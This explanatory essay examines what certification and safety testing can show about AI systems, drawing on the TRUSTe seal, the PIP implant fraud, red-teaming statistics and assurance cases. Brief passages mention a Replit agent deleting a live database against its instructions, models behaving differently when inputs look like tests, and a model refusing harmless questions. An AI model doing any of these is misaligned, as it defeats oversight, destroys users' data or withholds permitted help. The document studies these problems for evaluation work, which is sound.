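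TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version of the study appeared, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to obtain the seal and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. Even if this is true, it does not answer Edelman, since sites can improve and still be worse than average. A better defence is that the study measured something the seal did not promise. TRUSTe's rules allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week, and SiteAdvisor marked sites down for that. Edelman thought that users care about how a site behaves and take the seal as a sign of general good conduct.

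Later evidence supported the doubts about TRUSTe's checks but was less clear about the sites it certified. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection regulator, settled its complaint alleging that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. In *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, Listokin (2015) studied about 10,000 of the most visited websites and found some evidence that certified sites later did worse on privacy and security than similar sites. However, the result depended on which measure of privacy Listokin used.

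An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is much more demanding than TRUSTe's checks were, so TRUSTe's record is a poor guide to how well certified AI companies will behave. But it shows that a certificate can stay in use for years without indicating what buyers think it does. The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4% in 2006, and well-known companies such as Microsoft kept displaying the seal.

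### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had a certified quality system the whole time it was selling breast implants with a defective gel. It sold nearly a million of them between 2001 and 2010, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. About 30,000 French women received the implants, and more than 18,000 of these women had them removed.

PIP could not sell implants in Europe without approval from a notified body, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest court for civil cases, TÜV approved PIP's quality system for design, manufacture and final inspection in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After European law moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file and certified the design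 in March 2004. The file specified Nusil silicone gel.

From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved gel, which the Court of Justice of the European Union later described as inferior industrial silicone. TÜV checked the company 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules. PIP's staff knew when the auditors were coming and hid the unapproved gel before each visit. The French medical products agency discovered the substitution during an inspection in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a court eventually convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

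PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, but it did not invent purchases of the approved gel, Nusil. The records therefore showed no Nusil purchases in 2004, although PIP made about 20,000 implants that year of the type that was supposed to contain it, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004.

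TÜV argued that its auditors could not have been expected to notice. It said their job was to check by sampling whether PIP followed the approved system, as the standards for such audits require. Comparing gel purchases with output would have meant complicated accounting, it said, because PIP bought many materials for many products, and it had seen no reason to suspect the company. It also cited a report by the French health authorities to argue that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009.

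Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the maker's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the body must do whatever is necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but it left the conditions for liability to national law.

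The ruling was awkward because the evidence that should have prompted TÜV to look at the records was in those records. French courts disagreed about TÜV's responsibility before and after the ruling. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013 and awarded 1,700 women a provisional €3,400 each. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in July 2015, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the women technically had to pay the money back as a result. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to the appeal court in Paris.

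The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence then reached the opposite conclusion in a parallel case. Its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains that silicone implants were already under suspicion, so TÜV should have compared the gel purchases with the number of implants. The court reasoned that this would have led to surprise visits that would have exposed the fraud. It admitted claims from 13,456 women. Three months later, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also ruled against TÜV, but held it responsible only from September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

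In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV was at fault. The auditors accepted that they had checked the purchasing records, so the missing gel was an obvious anomaly in records they had already examined. But the Aix court had ordered compensation for implants from April 2001 onwards, before the fraud began and well before the 2004 audit that should have detected it. The Cour de cassation therefore overturned the order for damages and sent that part of the case to a court in Lyon. On the same day, it partly overturned the Paris judgment (*Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541*, 2023). *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that two more of its rulings, in 2024, confirmed that the certifier could be liable.

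The case shows that process certification can miss fraud. Auditors who announce their visits and read what the company gives them can certify a system that the company follows only while they are there. Certifying the design did not help either, because the implants women received did not match it. A laboratory could have revealed the substitution by analysing implants from the production line, and the Toulon court criticised TÜV for never taking a sample.

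The audit could also have succeeded without laboratory tests if somebody had compared two available sets of figures. An AI auditor could similarly compare, for example, the safety tests a company has recorded with the computing time it paid for. Such comparisons are harder to cheat than interviews, because the company would have to falsify several records consistently.

Surprise audits are another remedy, though manufacturers dislike them. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement from the association of TÜV certifiers, warns that the European Commission's plans for medical devices would largely abolish surprise audits. The association has a stake in this because its members carry out the audits.

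The PIP case is weak evidence about honest companies. PIP's managers knew that the gel was not the approved one, and no management system is designed to stop the people who run it from cheating. An honest company can use an audit to find mistakes it didn't know about, but the case doesn't show how often this works. A single scandal also can't provide a failure rate, because certified manufacturers whose implants were fine get little coverage.

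### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

Software engineers had a similar dispute long before AI standards existed. Many software safety standards list the reviews, tests and documents that developers must complete, and require more of them where a failure would do more harm. This is partly because testing alone can rarely show that software is reliable enough for an aircraft, so certifiers also consider how carefully the developers worked.

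*Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report by the US National Research Council, challenged this reliance on process. It called for developers to state exactly what they claimed about a system, including the conditions under which the claim would hold, and to provide direct evidence that the system had those properties. Evidence that they had followed a good process would not be enough. This approach is one form of what people now call an assurance case or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

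A defender of process standards could reply that direct evidence is worth little without a good process, and the committee largely agreed. Evidence about a product has to concern the version people use, and showing that it does takes disciplined record-keeping. In the PIP case, TÜV had examined the file for one implant and surgeons put in another. An AI company can create the same mismatch without dishonesty if it tests a model in March, changes it in April and keeps citing the March results. Process evidence is needed to connect the test to the product, but it cannot replace the test.

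The committee also complained that there was little reliable data on how often software failed and why. Without that data, nobody could tell which development practices made software safer. Coglianese and Lazer had described this problem four years earlier.

### What a study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need

It is still early for a study of ISO/IEC 42001, since few companies can have completed a full three-year cycle of certification.

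Time alone will not reveal whether certification makes AI systems safer. Viswanathan and colleagues could use government injury data for both certified and uncertified workplaces, but there is no comparable record of the harm that each company's AI systems cause. Counting complaints would be misleading, because a certified company must give people a way to complain and might therefore record more complaints than a careless competitor with worse products.

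Tests by outsiders could supply the missing measure in narrow fields. Researchers could give the same set of CVs to 200 ranking tools every year and count how often each one ranks a good applicant too low. They could then match makers that became certified during the study with makers that did not, and compare how their error rates changed, as others did with injuries. This would not work for the developers of the most advanced models, because there are too few of them to form a comparison group.

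Until somebody does such a study, the injury results are a reasonable guide to failures that a company hears about, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, but a much weaker guide to hidden failures like the CV tool's.

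## Why can tests not show that an AI system is safe overall?

A test can show that an AI system fails, and it can put an upper limit on how often the system fails under the test conditions. It cannot show that the system is safe overall, because serious failures may be too rare to appear in any feasible number of trials, and real use differs from the test in ways nobody can fully list. Even a known failure may do great harm in one workplace and almost none in another.

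### What a clean result proves

Suppose a system fails at random in a fraction p of its uses. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 0.3%, the system has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 trials in a row. Statisticians who work at 95% confidence treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce so clean a result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, when n is large,

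p ≈ 3 / n

This is the upper bound, the highest failure rate that the result does not rule out. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so a system that has passed 1,000 trials may never fail. But its maker cannot use those trials to rule out 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

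Drug researchers have used this rule for decades. When nobody in a trial has had a suspected side effect, regulators expect researchers to use the rule to state how common the effect could still be, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them could still give harmful answers to 0.57% of such requests, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing. At one in 10,000, the chance would be 95%, so passing would hardly distinguish that model from one that never gives a harmful answer.

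### The argument about aircraft software

Engineers had this dispute about flight control software in the early 1990s. The usual requirement was a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm the stricter figure for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met that requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

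Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered a method in which developers test a program, fix each bug they find and extrapolate from how quickly the failures become rarer. Using data from six real programs, they calculated that if the improvement continued at the same pace, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

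Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and gave a rule of thumb. If all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, we can give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. In a talk, Strigini (2025) recalled that Littlewood's doubts began in the 1980s, when Airbus salespeople were describing computerised flight controls as safe, with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. That figure was a requirement, and Littlewood asked how the company knew that the controls met it.

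Airliners have been remarkably safe, as Strigini said in the same talk. This is consistent with the argument, which established only that testing alone could not have shown, before the first passengers boarded, that the software was as safe as the salespeople said. It did not establish that the software was dangerous.

Developers can test some AI systems faster than engineers could test aircraft software. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion requirement needs only about 16 months of testing. A chatbot or a tool that ranks CVs is somewhat like this, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once. A large company can afford to test three million short questions. An agent that works on each task for several hours is much closer to the aircraft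 case.

However, each of the three million answers still has to be judged a failure or not. People can't read them all, so researchers usually have another model judge them. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used two such judges to decide whether models had refused harmful requests, and the judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both had labelled. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms in three million trials, which people could check by hand. Missed failures are worse, because nobody looks at those answers again. If the judge misses half of all failures, the true bound is twice as high as the calculated one.

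### Tests that do not resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their trials at random from the situations the system will meet. The CV-ranking company in the earlier example clearly broke this assumption when it tested only on sales staff and sold to hospitals, but the error can be much harder to see. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 customer questions, of which 10 are in Portuguese, and the chatbot answers all 1,000 correctly. Using the rule, the company reports an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. It then launches the chatbot in a market where 30% of customers write in Portuguese. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26% for that language, so nearly 8% of all customers could get wrong answers even if the chatbot never fails in any other language.

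Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This difference is partly intended, because the benchmarks imitate people who want to cause harm, while the real questions came from ordinary users. The benchmarks could still resemble what attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

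Unless some argument connects the test questions to real ones, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on how often the system will fail in use. The inputs that cause failures could be almost absent from the test but common among customers. Attackers make this worse because they search for such inputs. If one finds a wording that works and posts it online, thousands of people can copy it, and the average failure rate on a fixed list of prompts then does little to predict later failures.

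### Repeated runs and reworded questions

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so that each one adds new information. Language models complicate this because they choose each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. The same question can therefore get a refusal one day and a harmful answer the next.

Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different runs. Verdicts were especially unstable for requests for copyrighted text, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same verdict. For one model, a single run matched the majority verdict in 92.5% of cases. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

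The 3/n bound can still hold when a model's answers vary randomly. If testers draw fresh questions and use the same settings as customers, one run per question gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate. But one safe answer doesn't show that the model will handle that question safely every time. Testing at temperature zero, where answers vary least, also gives a misleading average if the product runs at a higher temperature.

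Agents vary in more ways because they choose a series of actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents did the same thing when they repeated a task, when a tool returned an error and when a user reworded an instruction, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". It tested 15 models released over two years and found that their ability had grown much faster than their reliability.

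The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions of the sort that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants. The variants change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but need the same skill.

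The researchers, all from Google, ran every question six times on each of 18 models. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The stricter score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

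If every try were independent and had a 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real scores are much higher because a model gets most questions right every time and a few wrong nearly every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model failed in all six runs. Running the same question again therefore adds much less information than asking a new one.

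The clusters are also hard to predict. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with failures in 78 of its 108 runs. The other three variants produced 11 failures between them. A tester who had picked only one of those three would have concluded that the models had the skill.

The choice between the two scores matters a great deal to a certifier. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. A customer who asks a chatbot one question a week could reasonably use the single-try score, but a company that puts 16 such steps into an automated process, where any error ruins the result, needs the strict one.

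These scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the test includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. The human comparison is also incomplete. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, but nobody asked them to answer all four versions four times.

Most other benchmarks contain families of similar questions too, often without saying so. Kaur recommends a standard correction from survey research. If the questions come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

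n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 520 prompts in AdvBench fall into groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, they are equivalent to about 153 independent prompts. The upper bound after a run with no failures then rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats the correction as a first approximation, but ignoring the correlation certainly makes the bound too low. The same problem arises when an expert tries 100 attacks in a row and learns from each one, because the whole series counts as one trial when calculating the bound.

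### Results that go out of date

Butler and Finelli assumed that the chance of failure stays constant, and warned that a system whose failure rate changed would need even more testing. AI systems change often. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions in the summer of 2026, but by the time they scored the models, Google had retired it and was redirecting requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had tested a product built on the older model would have been running a different one within months, without changing its own code.

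A test of one version of a model is not evidence about the next, whether the next is better or worse. New versions are often better. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Strictly speaking, though, an update resets the count of clean trials to zero unless somebody can show that the change doesn't affect what the tests measured. This is hard to show for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one behaviour can alter others.

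Test results depend on a model's settings as well as its version. Developers can usually choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and less reasoning is cheaper. When Kelly and colleagues reduced reasoning from high to low for Gemini 4 Carbon, the strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while the score on visual tasks fell by only 3.1 points. If a provider tests a model at the high setting and later switches to the low one to save money, much of the evidence is no longer valid, even though the model is the same.

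A system's surroundings can change while the system stays the same, such as when customers start to ask about a new product or criminals learn a new trick. Bisconti and Galisai note that a single evaluation at launch can't cover such changes, and that repeating the full evaluation after each one may cost too much.

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel because they knew when the auditors were coming, but a model's behaviour can change in tests without anyone planning it. More trials of the same kind do not help, because the model can recognise those too, and three million clean trials might show only how it behaves in tests. Testers can make their tests look more like real work, or examine samples of real conversations after release, although by then the public is using the system.

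### What the score measures

Even if all these problems were solved and two laboratories obtained the same score, the score would matter only if it measured the right thing. Researchers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a result supports claims about the quality the test is supposed to measure.

A safety test's name is an unreliable guide to what it measures. Kaur examined eight test suites that people cite as evidence that a model is safe to release. One of them, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. A model can choose the right answer about why a chemical is dangerous and still help someone misuse it. Another, XSTest, uses 250 harmless prompts to measure how often a model refuses when it shouldn't. Both are useful, but a good score on either doesn't show that a model refuses dangerous requests.

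In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested or covered something with no clear definition. "Harmlessness" is one example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a difference between two models was due to chance.

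The review also explains how a sensible test can mislead. Suppose a benchmark takes its questions from a school mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam's writers will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The exam could still be a fair test of its intended students, who can use a calculator for larger numbers outside the exam.

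The review covers papers up to 2024, and some later work is better. Kelly and colleagues, for example, give a confidence interval for every score. But a precise score is not necessarily valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to cover.

One proposed remedy is to combine many imperfect benchmarks, as psychologists do with personality tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that the errors of individual tests should then tend to cancel out. This works only for errors that differ from test to test. If every benchmark of harmful requests states the request bluntly, an average over 20 of them will not show how a system handles requests disguised as a scene in a novel.

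### The same failure in two hospitals

Even a perfect measurement of how often an AI system fails would not show how much harm it does, because that also depends on how people use it. For example, software that looks for tumours in scans might miss 5 out of every 100. In one hospital, a radiologist reads every scan and the software only decides which ones come first, so the five patients wait a few days longer. In another hospital, which uses the same software with the same test report, the radiologist reads only the scans it flags, so the five patients go home without a diagnosis. Staff cuts could also lead the first hospital to adopt the second's practice without any change to the software.

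Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a program that predicts when machines will break down. The prediction has little direct effect. The danger depends on how operators interpret it, whether the maintenance schedule changes in response, and whether people have learned to ignore it after too many false alarms. A laboratory test of the program does not include these people.

Even technical-sounding properties such as robustness depend on how a system is used. A technical report from ISO and IEC on neural networks describes robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance under any circumstances, which no finite test could establish. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that robustness has a definite meaning only once someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and against which changes. A video filter for children should let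 nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some good videos. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept false alarms. Hospital software may have to cope with a new model of scanner, and a self-driving car has to cope with people who deliberately try to fool it.

Failures also vary in severity. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Recovering from such a deletion takes an afternoon with a recent backup, but without one the loss could put a company out of business. The researchers deliberately left safety out of their overall reliability score because they feared that averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

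A car seat can pass or fail a safety test because the standard specifies the size of the child and the kind of crash. Calling a general-purpose chatbot safe without naming a use is a claim about its use by everyone, including students, doctors, lonely teenagers and fraudsters. No test could confirm that claim, because it does not specify what the chatbot would have to do to pass.

### What measurement can still do

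Safety tests are still useful, and Kaur wrote partly to oppose the conclusion that they are worthless. Many harms are common enough for a modest test to detect. For example, a model with an unacceptable failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent trials without a failure. Kaur compares safety tests with drug trials. After disasters such as thalidomide, medicine kept its trials and began to match its claims to the size of the study.

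Skilled testers can also gather much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts provides. Kaur gives a made-up example of an attack method that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting equally strong evidence could take about 4,400 ordinary prompts if the unsafe model fails on one in 1,000 and the acceptable one on one in 2,000. A high success rate alone does not make a method informative, since an attack that works on nearly every model does little to distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. To know how much evidence a failed attack provides, testers must first try the method on models already known to be unsafe and on others known to be acceptable. Few developers publish the results of such trials, and a model that recognises tests could still make the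 comparison unreliable.

Too much doubt about measurement can also leave risks unaddressed. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argued that engineers can measure the reliability of some software, but not all. Standards tend to leave out such measurements because they aren't always practical. A developer that does only what the standard requires may therefore fail to reduce a risk it could have measured.

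A standard can deal with much of this by specifying how developers must report results, even where it sets no threshold. Bisconti and Galisai propose that laboratories state a confidence interval for every safety measure and report how much results vary between runs and types of hardware. In their view, a test of an AI system is reproducible if the measured property stays stable under controlled changes, even if the outputs differ. The provider would also publish a list of untested functions and interactions.

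Developers could do much of this with little effort, yet few do. In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. That result, in Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, was four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report did not state how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users would need that number because they receive individual answers.

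Standards can also make test results expire. Bisconti and Galisai distinguish what a provider can monitor continuously, such as error rates in its logs, from what it needs to retest at intervals or after a significant change. They want the provider to write down beforehand which changes count as significant. A provider that decides this after an update has an obvious incentive to call the update minor and avoid a new test.

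## Which claims about a single AI system can be certified?

A certifier can confirm a claim about an AI system if the claim names the task, the conditions and the required result, and if somebody can gather the evidence for it. A proof or a measurement may be enough for a narrow claim. A broad claim needs an argument that combines many pieces of evidence, and a person has to judge whether the argument holds.

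| Claim, from narrow to broad | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No small change to this image alters the label | A mathematical proof, in some methods combined with sampling |
| The software finds at least 85% of cases of one disease, in stated patients and with a stated camera | A trial on such patients, with a trusted diagnosis to compare against |
| The system is reliable and fair enough for one use | Measurements, plus a judgement about what is enough |
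| The vehicle can drive itself in a stated area without unreasonable risk | An assurance case that outsiders have examined, with audits, tests and monitoring behind it |
| The system is safe in any use | No feasible evidence would be enough |

### A mathematical guarantee for one image

Altering an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can often change an image classifier's answer. Randomised smoothing guarantees that sufficiently small alterations won't change the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how large those alterations can be. Researchers call this guarantee a certificate, although no certification body issues it.

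The method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each copy and has the classifier label them all. The label with the most votes is the answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and σ is its standard deviation, so a larger σ means stronger noise. The probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label is pA, and the probability that it gets the runner-up label is pB. The answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

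R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A normally distributed value has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

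The proof works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and the vote can't change much. In the worst case, a shift of 0.64 would reduce the winner's share from 90% to 50% and raise the runner-up's from 10% to 50%, so any smaller shift leaves the winner ahead.

The formula measures a change by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.64 allows a change of 0.64 to one value, or of about 0.0017 to every value, and the second change is less than half the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A white sticker of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background changes the image by a distance of about 17, so the guarantee does not cover it.

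The label may also be wrong. If the classifier calls a scan with a tumour healthy in 90% of the noisy copies, the certificate guarantees that it will keep calling the scan healthy after any small change. Researchers therefore count the images that have both the right label and a large enough radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and his co-authors reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. Stronger noise can increase the radius, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise.

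Every new image needs its own calculation. The program can't calculate pA and pB exactly, so it estimates them from a sample of noisy copies of the image. Cohen and his co-authors used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong, so the guarantee is partly statistical. Some other methods can prove such a claim with certainty, but they are harder to apply to large networks.

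### Measured performance on one task

Most buyers care more about whether the label is right. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. No doctor has to read the photographs. The authorisation was a regulator's decision, not a certificate, but it rested on the kind of claim that a product certificate could contain.

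The developers tested IDx-DR at ten primary care practices on 900 people with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Specialists provided the reference diagnosis by grading more detailed images of the same eyes. The developers had set minimums beforehand of 85% for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the software identifies, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears. The software achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

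The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not rule out a true value below 85%. Whoever sets a minimum sensitivity has to specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval must reach it. Requiring the lower end to reach it is stricter and needs more patients.

The claim also covers only the stated conditions, meaning these patients, this definition of the disease and the camera model in the trial. Another clinic could meet all of them and still get a different service from the software, because the disease may be rarer there. At the measured rates, 1,000 patients would produce these results:

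| Share of patients with the disease | Correct referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Missed cases | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 174 | 74 | 26 | 70% |
| 5% | 44 | 88 | 6 | 33% |

A certificate that gave only sensitivity and specificity would be accurate in both clinics, but two out of three referrals in the second would be unnecessary.

Kuch and Kirmes are more pessimistic about complex models such as deep neural networks. They think certifiers must assess these models indirectly, through the management system and monitoring, and they call the certification of AI management systems "the only trust anchor available". That goes too far for narrow claims. IDx-DR uses neural networks, and its developers could measure its performance without being able to explain every decision. Kuch and Kirmes's view is stronger for properties like general robustness or absence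 of bias, because two laboratories might choose different measures and reach opposite verdicts.

### What happened when researchers tried assessment catalogues

An assessment catalogue is a long questionnaire that an assessor uses to examine a system's properties. The best-known is the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor rates how much harm a failure in each area could do, sets objectives and criteria for the areas that matter, and records the measures that meet them. The assessor then weighs conflicts between areas and decides whether the system passes.

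*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) applies an AI certification catalogue to RIOT, an art installation. A visitor stands in front of a film about a riot while a webcam photographs their face. Software called EmoPy classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues.

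The researchers examined EmoPy's reliability and fairness, and it passed on neither. They judged that better tests and documentation would make its reliability certifiable. Fairness would take much more work, because the developers had not defined a measure of fairness or the groups to compare. The developers had also stopped working on EmoPy, so nobody was left to make these improvements.

The catalogue made some of the work harder because it deals with documents, never directs the assessor to the code, and gives no guidance on how to answer its questions. The researchers also looked at two alternatives. TÜV Austria, a certifier, has published only a summary of its catalogue, so outsiders can't apply it. The public audit offices of five European countries have published theirs in full, with a spreadsheet for auditors, but it seems to require more expertise to use.

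For the next attempt, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the software so that they could change it. Their copy of the old model was right about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four emotions. The existing documents reported accuracy, and only a new test showed that the model's average confidence was about 27%. They concluded that nobody could depend on the model. More precisely, its confidence scores were nearly useless, since the model was right twice as often as they implied.

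The researchers then added training images, labelled them by race, gender and age, and built a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68% and average confidence to 79%. The researchers counted both as improvements, but the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points on average. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could require calibration curves, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. These curves would have shown the problem in both models.

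The new model passed the assessment for both reliability and fairness. The assessors could measure most of what they needed, but each measurement led to a decision that the catalogue left to them.

| What the assessors measured | Result | What they had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 68.2% | That 60% was the minimum |
| Largest gap in accuracy between racial groups | 7.85 percentage points | That this was acceptable |
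| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | 45.6% | That it did not matter much, since few visitors to the installation are elderly |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.9% | That the operator could keep the camera in focus |

Autischer and colleagues do not explain why the minimum was 60% or how large a gap would have been unacceptable. Even the measurements involved some judgement. The labels for race and age came from another AI model, so its mistakes affect the fairness figures.

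The decision about elderly people is the easiest to defend, because the researchers tied it to the model's intended use. They add that anyone who wanted to use the model elsewhere would have to solve the problem before certification. But they built, tested and judged the system themselves. An independent assessor might have accepted all four decisions, or set the minimum at 70% and failed the model on the same evidence.

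The catalogue was more useful for developing the system than for judging it. Its questions led the researchers to look for groups missing from the training data and to test the effects of poor lighting and head coverings. A provider can benefit from such checks even without a certificate.

### Assurance cases for automated driving

A driverless car has to handle more situations than any trial or questionnaire could cover, so its makers use assurance cases, which they usually call safety cases.

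Suppose a company claims that its self-driving taxi is acceptably safe in one city, on roads with a limit of 60 km/h, by day and night but not in snow. These conditions are the taxi's operational design domain. The company divides the claim into smaller ones, such as that the taxi stops for pedestrians at night and that it pulls over safely if a sensor fails. To support the claim about pedestrians, it might present results from 200 runs on a test track and 100,000 in a simulator. The simulator results count only if the simulator resembles real streets, so the company needs evidence for that too. It continues until every claim rests on something an assessor can check.

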